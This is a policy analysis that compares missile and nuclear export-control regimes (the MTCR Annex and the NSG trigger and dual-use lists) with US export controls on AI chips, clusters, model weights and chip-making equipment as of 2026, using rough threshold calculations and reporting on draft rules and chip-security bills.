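The ban on transferring missile factories has held up better than the presumption of denial. Both the 2018 American proposal and Biden's 2025 memorandum loosened the treatment of finished systems but did not change the rule on complete production facilities. Factories are treated more strictly because a country that buys an assembly line can make as many drones as it likes and sell them to anyone, while a country that buys finished drones depends on the seller for spare parts and replacements, which gives the seller some control over how it uses them.

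For AI chips, the obvious counterpart is a chip factory and its machines. In a letter opposing H200 sales, the House Select Committee on China (2025) credited controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory with keeping the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and CXMT from making key parts of AI chips at scale. The committee was advocating a position, and by August 2026 James reported that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market. Both claims can be true, because domestic suppliers can dominate a market that gets few imports and still make too few chips to meet demand.

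Chips are the production facilities for AI models. BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba. If all of them were H200s, with a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 16 days. At a third of that speed they would take less than seven weeks, and Alibaba could then use them to train another model. Officials who applied the MTCR's logic to AI models would refuse to export a cluster on this scale, but the January rule subjects it to case-by-case review. BIS evidently saw part of the problem, because the rule limits what cloud providers may do with models trained on the exported chips.

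Model weights fit the missile tiers least well. A country that buys one missile needs a factory to make a second, so regime members can sometimes approve a missile while refusing the factory. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them and use the model's answers to train other models. A presumption of denial with rare exceptions would therefore do little to protect weights, because a single exception would let the buyer run as many copies as its chips could support, unless the seller kept control of the hardware.

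## Working back from a system's capability to its components

A government that refuses to sell a missile achieves little if the buyer can import the motor, guidance set and steel and build the missile at home. The MTCR's members therefore started from a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km and listed what an engineer would need to build one. The resulting MTCR Annex has 20 numbered items, three of which the members have left empty for future use.

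Item 1 lists complete systems and Item 2 lists their major subsystems. Together, these two items make up Category I. Items 3 to 18 cover what goes into the subsystems or helps to make them, including motor parts, propellants, structural materials, navigation instruments, electronics, test stands and simulation software. Items 19 and 20 cover smaller complete systems and their stages and motors. Each item has the same five headings: components, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. "Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product, including training and consulting.

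The list covers large solid-fuel motors and also the parts, materials and equipment used to make and test them. Item 2 covers the motor. Item 3 covers its casing and the computer-controlled machines that press metal into tubes to make such casings. Item 6 covers maraging steel, a very strong alloy of iron and nickel, in sheets up to 5 mm thick. Item 4 covers propellant ingredients such as ammonium perchlorate and aluminium powder, and mixers that hold 110 litres or more. Item 15 covers stands that can test a motor with more than 68 kilonewtons of thrust.

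### Deriving the motor threshold

A motor's total impulse, measured in newton-seconds, is its thrust multiplied by its burn time, or equivalently its propellant mass multiplied by its exhaust speed. The Annex puts solid motors in Category I if their total impulse is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, and in Category II if it is at least 841,000 but below 1.1 million. The Annex gives no reason for either threshold, but we can check them roughly with basic rocket calculations.

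To fly 300 km, a missile needs a final speed of about 1,716 metres per second, ignoring air resistance and gravity during the burn. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 2,400 metres per second and its structure weighs a fifth as much as its propellant. Its launch mass must then be e^(1,716/2,400), or about 2.04, times its final mass. With a 500 kg payload and p kilograms of propellant, (500 + 1.2p) / (500 + 0.2p) = 2.04, so p is about 660 kg. The motor's total impulse is 660 × 2,400, or about 1.6 million newton-seconds, well above the Category I threshold.

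The lower threshold makes sense because a builder can stack two smaller motors. Under the same assumptions, a missile with two equal stages needs about 726,000 newton-seconds from each, which is below both thresholds. Air resistance and gravity raise that figure to about 916,000, within the Category II band, if they add 15 per cent to the speed the missile needs. The Category I threshold thus lies between what a single-stage missile needs and what each stage of a two-stage missile needs. Negotiators may also have rounded this threshold, since *Other Complete Subsystems*, a chapter of a US handbook on the Annex, gives it as 250,000 pound-seconds.

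Even the lower threshold misses the motors of some smaller missiles. By the same formula, a rocket that carries 100 kg for 300 km needs an impulse of only about 317,000 newton-seconds. The rocket itself is listed, because Item 19 has no minimum payload, but its motor falls below both thresholds. The Annex partly closes this gap by listing every rocket stage usable in a listed rocket, whatever its impulse. The handbook chapter *Complete Subsystems* explains that a stage generally includes structure, propellant and parts of a control system as well as the motor. A seller might therefore still be able to ship the motor by itself.

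Total impulse can also exaggerate a motor's usefulness. *Other Complete Subsystems* describes a small thruster that adjusts a spacecraft's path and can produce 440 newtons for up to 2,000 seconds. That comes to 880,000 newton-seconds, enough for Category II, though 440 newtons is only about the weight of 45 kg on Earth. With liquid engines, a larger tank lets the same engine burn for longer, so the Annex counts the impulse of the whole propulsion system the engine was designed or modified for.

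### From guidance sets to their instruments

A guidance set measures a vehicle's position and speed and sends commands to correct its course. Item 2 covers sets that can achieve an accuracy of 3.33 per cent of range or better. The Annex gives the example of a missile that lands half its payloads within 10 km of a target 300 km away. A conventional warhead that misses by 10 km is almost useless, but this accuracy is enough for a nuclear bomb, because half the shots at the centre of a city 20 km across would land inside it.

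A guidance set's accuracy depends on its accelerometers, which it uses to calculate the missile's speed. Range grows with the square of speed, so a 1 per cent error in speed shifts the impact point by about 2 per cent of the range. To keep the miss within 3.33 per cent of the range, the speed error must stay within about 1.67 per cent, or 29 metres per second.

Item 9 sets a much higher accuracy threshold. Apart from instruments that work above 100 g, which have a separate entry, it lists accelerometers only if, among other things, their scale factor, which converts acceleration into a reading, repeats to within 0.125 per cent. An error of that size would move the impact point by about 750 metres at 300 km. An unlisted accelerometer with four times the error would move it by 3 km, still well inside the 10 km circle. A country could therefore import unlisted accelerometers and use them in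 a guidance set that no regime member would normally sell it.

The drafters probably accepted this gap because a looser threshold would have covered many ordinary industrial sensors. Even at the present threshold, they had to exempt accelerometers made for drilling oil wells. The mixer threshold has a similar weakness. A motor at the Category I line holds about 460 kg of propellant, or roughly 260 litres. A mixer at the 110-litre threshold would need three batches to fill it, and so would an unlisted 100-litre mixer. Further down the list, thresholds depend less on the missile and more on which goods suppliers can separate from civilian trade.

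### "Usable in" and "designed for"

The Annex uses three phrases of differing breadth to connect parts to missiles. "Usable in" is the broadest and covers anything suitable for the purpose, even if nobody designed or adapted it for a missile. The Annex's example is that any military-specification memory circuit could work in a guidance system. "Designed or modified" covers items given properties that suit them to a missile, even if they have other uses. A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile still counts if a chemical plant could also use it. "Specially designed" is the narrowest and covers only items with no other function or use.

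The narrow wording favours the exporter, because a machine made for missile parts is not specially designed for missiles if it can also produce some other type of component. The regime's strictest rule, the ban on exporting missile factories, depends on this wording because the Annex defines those factories as facilities specially designed for complete Category I systems and subsystems. A plant that also makes aircraft parts might fall outside the ban, although officials could still control some of its machines through other entries.

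"Usable in" has the opposite fault of covering too much. The US government's Annex handbook, MTCR (2017), acknowledges that most Category II equipment, materials and technologies have uses besides delivering weapons of mass destruction. The drafters usually narrow the phrase with a numerical threshold. A gyroscope usable in a missile is on the list only if its reading drifts by less than half a degree an hour, and maraging steel is listed only above a certain strength and in certain shapes.

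The missile regime's control list covers jet engines in two ways. One entry covers small, fuel-efficient engines by thrust, weight and size, whatever their purpose. Another covers any engine designed or modified for a listed drone or cruise missile, whatever its specifications. An engine maker therefore can't avoid control just by changing the specifications or by calling a missile engine an aircraft engine. Manufacturers may still export listed engines as part of a manned aircraft, or as spare parts in quantities appropriate for a manned aircraft.

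### From 10²⁶ operations to a cluster

The same exercise for AI can start with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, completed in 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster must average about 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or one another. If they reach 40 per cent of their peak speed, the cluster needs a peak of about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

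Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak. Dividing 3.215 × 10¹⁹ by 9.89 × 10¹⁴ gives about 32,500 chips. Each H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the whole cluster has a TPP of about 514 million.

Officials can use this total to guide a threshold for single chips only if they also assume how many chips a developer can make work together. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, each chip would need a TPP of about 5,100. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

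| Assumption | H100s needed | TPP per chip in a 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days at 40% of peak | 32,500 | 5,100 |
| 30 days | 97,500 | 15,400 |
| One year | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| 20% of peak | 65,000 | 10,300 |
| 60% of peak | 21,700 | 3,400 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16,300 | 2,600 |

The 8-bit row assumes that the developer can train equally well with less precise numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The run still takes 10²⁶ operations and the chip's TPP stays the same, but the developer needs half as many chips.

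The number of chips needed also depends on their type. The same run would take about 25,000 of AMD's MI325X or 103,000 of Nvidia's older A100. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Since the H200 matches the H100 in peak arithmetic speed, the run would take about 195,000 H20s.

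Combining the assumptions widens the range much further. A developer using MI325X chips at 60 per cent of peak could train the model in a year with about 4,000 of them, while one using A100s at 20 per cent of peak would need about 618,000 to finish in 30 days. Missile engineers face trade-offs too, but they cannot extend a weak motor's burn time nearly as far as a developer can extend a training run.

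### From the cluster to chips, memory and machines

The main US entry for AI chips, 3A090.a, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with less powerful chips that have enough performance per square millimetre. The 4,800 threshold is close to the 5,100 in the table's first row, but this is probably a coincidence, since the 5,100 depends on the assumed limit of 100,000 chips. A developer able to run a million chips together would need a TPP of only about 514 per chip.

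A chip's performance depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so at peak speed the chip can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Training reuses each number many times, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Answering a single user depends more on memory bandwidth, because a typical model reads all its weights for every token (a word or part of one) it produces. If the weights take up 70 billion bytes, one H200 can read them about 69 times a second, which limits it to about 69 tokens a second for that user, however fast its arithmetic.

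A control on TPP alone would therefore allow chips that are weak at training but good at running models. BIS closed part of this gap in December 2024 by adding controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The January 2026 licensing policy for China also sets a limit on memory bandwidth.

A threshold could also be set on the speed of links between chips. Slow links leave chips waiting, which lowers utilisation. If utilisation falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the developer needs 65,000 H100s instead of 32,500. This makes the run more expensive but doesn't prevent it. BIS included link speed in its original chip entry but dropped it in October 2023, when it replaced the entry's first paragraph with simpler ones (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023).

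The next step back is the machines that make the chips. An H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, and roughly 60 fit on a 300 mm silicon wafer. If half of them work, 32,500 chips take about 1,100 wafers. If each wafer passes through a lithography machine 80 times, one machine that handles 150 wafers an hour could do all the exposures in about 24 days. Limiting the number of machines would therefore not prevent a run of this size. Officials have to control machines by how fine a pattern they can print, much as the MTCR controls metal-forming machines by how many axes they can coordinate.

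Machines also need spare parts and engineers to repair them. The MTCR's definition of "use" includes maintenance and repair, so members can control help with these too. The dispute over servicing is sharper in chip-making because one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for advanced lithography machines. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that China's own new immersion lithography tools (which print through a layer of liquid) are not ready for production, but that American and allied servicing speeds their development.

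The MATCH Act would cover both machines and servicing. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions, and the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from any ally that had not. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records that the European Union added semiconductor manufacturing and testing equipment, among other items, to its own list in November 2025.

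Design software is harder to fit into the scheme. The MTCR's Item 16 covers programs specially designed to model or simulate listed missiles, and few customers need such programs for anything else. Engineers use much the same programs to lay out a phone processor and an AI chip, so a control on software "specially designed" for AI chips would cover almost nothing, while a control on software "usable for" them would cover most of the industry's software. BIS also regulates chips through the factories that make them. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090.a and are "designed or marketed" for data centres unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, a November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to overcome that presumption for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is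 based.

The presumption addresses a problem that also arises in missile exports. A seller can describe a chip as a gaming product, much as it can describe a missile engine as an aircraft engine, and rules based on design or marketing give it a reason to do so. Once the factory has to presume that a chip is controlled, the seller's description alone is not enough to clear it.

The two lists compare as follows.

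| Missile list | AI counterpart | US control in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete missile | Weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP | None |
| Stage, motor or guidance set | Cluster | Licence for chips going to large data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Gyroscopes and motor casings | AI chips and high-bandwidth memory | Listed by performance |
| Mixers and metal-forming machines | Lithography and other chip-making machines | Listed by capability |
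| Missile simulation software | Chip design software | Some programs, plus the presumption for factories |

BIS listed the finished product, model weights, in its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but it never enforced that rule and formally removed the entry in November 2026. An exporter of missile parts can trace most entries back to a missile in Item 1 or Item 19, whereas the American AI list still has the parts and tools but no longer has a finished system to trace them to.

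### The same chip in a permitted and a forbidden cluster

Rocket stages have few civilian uses, and the main one, launching satellites, usually needs a Category I rocket anyway. Anyone importing a large stage is therefore almost certainly building something the regime controls. An exporter can infer far less from an order for H100s. A hospital group, a weather service and a company training a frontier model would all buy the same chip, and that chip is the same whether it is the first in a cluster or the 32,500th.

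The closest parallel to a data-centre chip in the missile list is the liquid engine, whose total impulse depends on the tanks around it. But an engineer has to redesign a rocket to fit larger tanks, while a data-centre operator can enlarge a cluster by adding chips, or switch chips from other work, such as running a shopping website, to training a model.

The Annex partly solves this problem for some parts. A guidance set that could steer a Category I missile may also suit a manned aircraft or a missile with a range under 300 km. Governments may treat sets designed for those uses as Category II if the buyer states how it will use them and the exporter sells only as many as that use requires. The Annex makes similar exceptions for some re-entry vehicles, steering systems and warhead mechanisms, but not for complete stages.

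Quantities are more informative for AI than for missiles, since a missile needs one guidance set and a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs thousands of chips. A laboratory with 500 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would take about 16 years to complete the run. US regulations reproduced on the site CustomsMobile require applicants for AI chip licences to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips they want to ship. Officials can therefore see how large a cluster each order could supply, but they cannot as easily see what happens after delivery. If 65 such laboratories each resold their 500 chips to the same developer, it would have 32,500 chips, enough to complete the run in about three months.

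The Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to control clusters as well as chips. In October 2022 it paired its first AI chip controls with a licence requirement for certain items intended for a "supercomputer" in China (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). Chips too slow for the control list could still end up in a cluster large enough to count as a supercomputer. *The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank IFP, warned of this when Nvidia had over 1.3 million H20s awaiting export to Chinese technology companies. At one-sixth of an H100 each, those chips would have matched about 217,000 H100s in peak arithmetic, more than six times what the 90-day run needs. IFP thought Tencent had very likely already broken the rule by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. That was an inference about one company's data centre, but it shows how hard it is to enforce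 a limit on clusters once the chips have arrived.

Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries, with more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H100s reach that figure. At 40 per cent of peak, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly one-43rd of the Californian threshold. BIS evidently did not work back from 10²⁶, or else left a very wide margin. A wide margin has some justification, because a developer needs far fewer chips if it takes longer or uses them more efficiently. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them.

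The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers them a lesser threat. Many of them run on the same kinds of chips that train large models. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters and data centres must perform robust due diligence on their customers, including their ownership. But a data centre cannot tell from a customer's ownership whether the customer is using chips to rank videos or train a model. To find out, the operator would have to monitor what runs on the chips, whereas a missile supplier never has to monitor the use of a rocket stage in this way.

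## The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list and dual-use list

Unlike missile suppliers, nuclear suppliers try to find out what a buyer does with the goods after delivery. When an NSG member sells a reactor to a country without nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check the plant for as long as it runs. The group requires these inspections only for items on its trigger list. A company selling industrial machinery from the dual-use list needs only a licence and some written promises.

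### The dividing line

The trigger list in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* covers items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. They include reactors and the plants that make fuel, enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. The dual-use list covers industrial goods that have many non-nuclear uses but could make a major contribution to a nuclear bomb, or to a nuclear plant outside IAEA inspection. It includes machine tools, furnaces and strong metals, and most entries set numerical thresholds.

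Some types of equipment appear on both lists. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a thin-walled cylinder so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Its motor needs a device called a frequency changer, which supplies alternating current at a much higher frequency than the 50 or 60 hertz of the mains. The dual-use list covers any frequency changer that delivers at least 40 volt-amperes at 600 hertz or more and holds the frequency to within 0.2 per cent. Some textile machines and high-speed machine tools need such devices too. The trigger list has the same frequency and stability thresholds but covers only frequency changers designed or prepared to drive centrifuge motors. Two frequency changers with the same specifications can therefore be on different lists, and only exporting the one on the trigger list leads to inspections.

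The dual-use list covers maraging steel, which is also on the missile list, if it can reach a tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals, except in pieces no more than 75 mm long in any direction. But a centrifuge rotor tube made from this steel is on the trigger list if its wall is up to 12 mm thick and its diameter is between 75 and 650 mm. The trigger list also covers very pure graphite for reactors, in quantities above 1 kg, if its impurities are equivalent to less than five parts per million of boron, which absorbs the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

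The strength threshold matters because stronger steel lets a centrifuge spin faster before it bursts. The stress in a thin spinning tube equals its density multiplied by the square of its wall speed, so the tube bursts when that speed reaches the square root of strength divided by density. Ordinary structural steel (400 megapascals, 7,850 kg per cubic metre) bursts at about 226 metres per second. Maraging steel at the threshold, with a density of about 8,000 kg per cubic metre, bursts at about 494 metres per second. The separation a centrifuge achieves in one pass grows roughly with the square of the wall speed, so maraging steel allows nearly five times as much separation.

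The 600 hertz threshold works best for small centrifuges. A motor with a single pair of magnetic poles turns once per cycle, so at 600 hertz a rotor 10 cm wide has a wall speed of only 188 metres per second, too slow to be of much use for enrichment. A rotor 60 cm wide with the same motor type would reach 494 metres per second at about 260 hertz, and its power supply would fall below the dual-use threshold. A country starting its first enrichment programme would struggle to build a rotor that size, which may be why this gap in the controls has mattered little.

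The dual-use list also covers software and encryption keys that unlock a frequency changer's full performance, since a manufacturer could otherwise sell a powerful device with a software limit and send the key later. Chip companies could do the same with AI processors, so a performance threshold for chips would also need to cover the software and keys that unlock them.

The American test of whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres resembles the nuclear trigger list's phrase "especially designed or prepared", but officials can infer much less from it. Hardly anyone buys equipment designed for uranium enrichment except to enrich uranium, whereas chips designed for data centres are the ordinary product of a very large industry. A trigger list for AI would need an item with few innocent buyers. A very large computing cluster comes closest, but even that might be used to run a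 chatbot for millions of people.

### What a trigger-list sale requires

The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) sets out the conditions for trigger-list exports. Its title mentions South Korea because the country's ambassador chaired the group that year. The conditions apply to sales to countries without nuclear weapons, such as the sale of a power reactor by a company in a member state.

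The buyer's government must first give a formal assurance that excludes any use leading to a nuclear explosive device. A promise from the electricity company that will run the reactor is not enough.

The country must also have an agreement in force with the IAEA that puts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, present and future, known as full-scope safeguards. The sale of one reactor therefore depends on inspection of every other civilian nuclear plant in the country, whoever built it. Inspectors check the operators' records against their own counts and measurements, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect promptly if about a bomb's worth of material goes missing, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

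The guidelines also cover what happens if the agreement collapses. If the buyer ends it, safeguards must continue on everything the supplier transferred and anything the buyer made with it. If the IAEA can no longer do the work, the supplier and buyer should agree on another way of checking, and a buyer who rejects this should let the supplier take the goods back. A reactor that has run for ten years would be hard to take back, so this last provision is probably more useful as a threat than as a remedy.

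The two governments also agree on how well the buyer must physically protect the plant and its fuel, following IAEA recommendations, and on who is responsible for protection during transport. The buyer's government then carries out these measures.

The buyer must also promise that if it passes the reactor on, the next recipient will give the same assurances. The promise covers trigger-list items that come from the supplied plant or that the buyer makes with the supplied technology. To pass on the most dangerous items, such as plutonium or an enrichment plant, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent. Even if the buyer accepts all this, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

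### Stricter criteria for enrichment and reprocessing

Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce the material for a bomb directly. Until 2011 the guidelines asked members only to show restraint in selling them. The members then agreed on a set of minimum criteria, and a buyer has to meet every one:

- It belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and fully complies with it.
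- The IAEA has not reported a serious breach of its safeguards that remains unresolved.
- It follows the NSG's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government covering non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
- It has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards.

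The buyer also needs an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or a regional accounting arrangement while it works towards a protocol. The regional option suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency.

For enrichment, the guidelines extend to the design of the plant. Suppliers should seek a legally binding commitment from the buyer not to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent, and should as far as practicable build the plant so that it cannot exceed that level. For technology proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008, they should supply equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy, which the industry calls a black box. The 20 per cent limit is weaker than it sounds, because uranium at that level has received about nine-tenths of the enrichment work that weapons-grade uranium needs. It is useful partly because it gives inspectors a clear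 threshold to monitor.

### The dual-use list's test

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) set a risk test for exports of goods on the dual-use list. Members should not approve a sale for a bomb programme or an uninspected nuclear plant, or when there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to either use or to nuclear terrorism. The guidelines do not define "unacceptable", but they list nine factors to consider, including the buyer country's treaty memberships, any history of clandestine purchasing, and whether the goods suit the stated use and that use suits the customer.

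If a textile company with one mill orders 300 frequency changers, officials might ask how many spinning machines it owns. If the answer satisfies them, the company states how and where it will use the devices and assures them that neither the devices nor any copies will go into a bomb programme or an uninspected plant. Members need a right of consent over resale only when the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines. The buyer does not have to accept safeguards, and IAEA inspectors do not count the frequency changers. Members must also be able to control unlisted items intended for a bomb programme.

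When an uncontrolled product contains a controlled part, governments decide whether the part is the product's "principal element" by weighing its quantity, value and technical know-how, and whether the buyer could feasibly remove it. Under this test, an AI server would count as a shipment of AI chips, because the chips account for most of its value and a technician can remove them.

Members notify one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, to stop buyers from shopping around. A member that receives an essentially identical order should consult the government that refused before approving it. Members adopted this rule against undercutting in a memorandum alongside the list. The second government can still approve the sale, but it must first explain its reasons to the government that refused. Members should also show particular restraint in trigger-list sales to a country if more than one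 of them has refused dual-use goods to a company or institute there. The United States and China, the two main suppliers of AI chips, have no comparable arrangement, so a buyer that Washington refuses can ask Huawei without any Chinese official having to consult the United States.

### The Zangger Committee, Iraq and the Indian exception

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" comes from the NPT, which took effect in 1970. Its members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment especially designed or prepared to process, use or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The treaty did not name the equipment, so in 1971 a group of suppliers began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to work out what the phrase covered. The Zangger Committee published a list in 1974 and called it a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggered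 safeguards. The safeguards covered only the exported item and the material it produced.

India had not joined the NPT, and it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada with heavy water from the United States. The NSG adopted the Zangger list and added conditions on physical protection and technology. It also included France, which did not join the NPT until 1992.

The NSG took longer to require full-scope safeguards. The United States made them a legal condition of its nuclear exports in 1978, but other suppliers, including West Germany, went on selling without them for more than a decade, so American companies lost business and buyers could avoid the condition. The NSG adopted it in April 1992. A supplier that sets a strict condition alone may therefore wait a long time for others to adopt it, though the American example may have made the eventual agreement easier.

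Iraq was a member of the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards, but inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been secretly trying to enrich uranium with the help of industrial goods that the trigger list did not cover. This discovery made the need for broader controls urgent, and the NSG's members adopted the dual-use list in 1992, at the same time as the full-scope condition.

The conditions have had exceptions from the start. Members may supply a country without full-scope safeguards if the goods are essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia cited this exception in 2001 when it sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although most other members disagreed. The safeguards requirement also does not apply to contracts that predate a supplier's acceptance of the guidelines. China, which joined the group in 2004, relied on an earlier agreement to justify building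 more reactors in Pakistan.

The NSG made its largest exception for India in September 2008, when it agreed, after weeks of American lobbying, that members could sell India trigger-list items for civilian plants under safeguards. India stayed outside the NPT, kept its weapons and did not accept safeguards on its military plants. In return it promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, to open the civilian ones to inspectors, and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

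Supporters argued, correctly, that more Indian reactors would come under inspection. Critics answered that imported fuel for power stations would free India's scarce uranium for bombs, and that a group founded because of an Indian test was now rewarding India. Ireland, Austria and New Zealand were among the governments that held out longest. The exception required consensus, so the United States could not grant it alone, but no other country could have obtained it. States that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian trade saw that a sufficiently important buyer could get the trade while keeping its weapons. The 2011 criteria limited the damage a little, because they require buyers of enrichment and reprocessing plants to belong to the NPT, which still excludes India.

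### The March 2026 draft rule for AI chips

Governments could attach similar conditions to AI chips, such as location checks, security standards for the data centre, reports from its operator and inspections. The US Commerce Department drafted a rule of this kind in early 2026. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing it, reported for Reuters on 5 March that larger orders would face stricter conditions. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators.

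The table compares the reported conditions with the nearest nuclear ones. The third column shows how much training compute the largest order in each tier could supply in 90 days if the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak.

| Chips | Reported condition | FLOP in 90 days | Nearest nuclear condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them from joining a larger cluster | 3 × 10²⁴ | Enrichment plants built so that they cannot exceed 20 per cent |
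| Up to 100,000 | Assurances between governments | 3 × 10²⁶ | Assurance of non-explosive use |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | 6 × 10²⁶ | Safeguards |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees | More than 6 × 10²⁶ | Physical protection, for the guarantees only |

By this measure, a thousand chips are harmless unless a buyer combines them with others. For small orders, the draft relied on software to prevent this by disabling the connection. A skilled buyer might remove the software, so the exporter would also have had to monitor the chips.

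The middle tier looks too wide. With about 32,500 H100s, a buyer can reach California's threshold for a frontier model in 90 days. An order three times that size would still have required assurances but no visits. Counting chips is also crude if officials don't adjust for their speed.

The NSG mostly varies its conditions by the kind of item and uses quantity only to exempt small amounts. For example, members may export up to 500 kg of natural uranium to a country in any twelve months without triggering the conditions. The limit covers the whole country, so a buyer cannot avoid it by splitting orders among several companies. A chip rule based on the size of each order or installation would need a similar country-wide limit.

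The draft also lacked a counterpart to full-scope safeguards. As reported, an American official might visit the data centre that received the American chips, but the buyer would not have had to open its other data centres or declare any Chinese chips it owned. The draft did not cover model weights either, according to Alper and Nellis. Under the nuclear guidelines, conditions apply to plutonium from a supplied reactor as well as to the reactor itself. By the same reasoning, conditions would apply to a model trained on supplied chips, and the buyer would need consent before sending the model's weights elsewhere.

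Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help against smuggling and make large data centres more secure. But he thought it was too broad, and worried that the administration meant to use it as leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his concern, because investing in data centres in the United States does not prevent chips from being smuggled elsewhere. The department said it wanted to follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

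Officials posted the rule for review by other agencies on 26 February under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", but withdrew it on 13 March without publishing it or giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) confirmed the withdrawal from the same government website. An administration official called the discussions preliminary, while a former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

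In November BIS graded its controls by country instead. Its rule on overseas data centres also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A licence requirement at least lets officials impose conditions, although buyers in unlisted countries may escape them.

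### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act comes closest of any bill to attaching conditions to the chips themselves. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad, which could be a site inspection, a company statement or a signal from the chip.

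A server at a known place would send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A chip that is switched off does not reply. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem much nearer only if someone extracts its secret key and puts it in another device.

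In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has an interest in the answer, but Nvidia has since moved toward his position. At the end of November it announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to run software that can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

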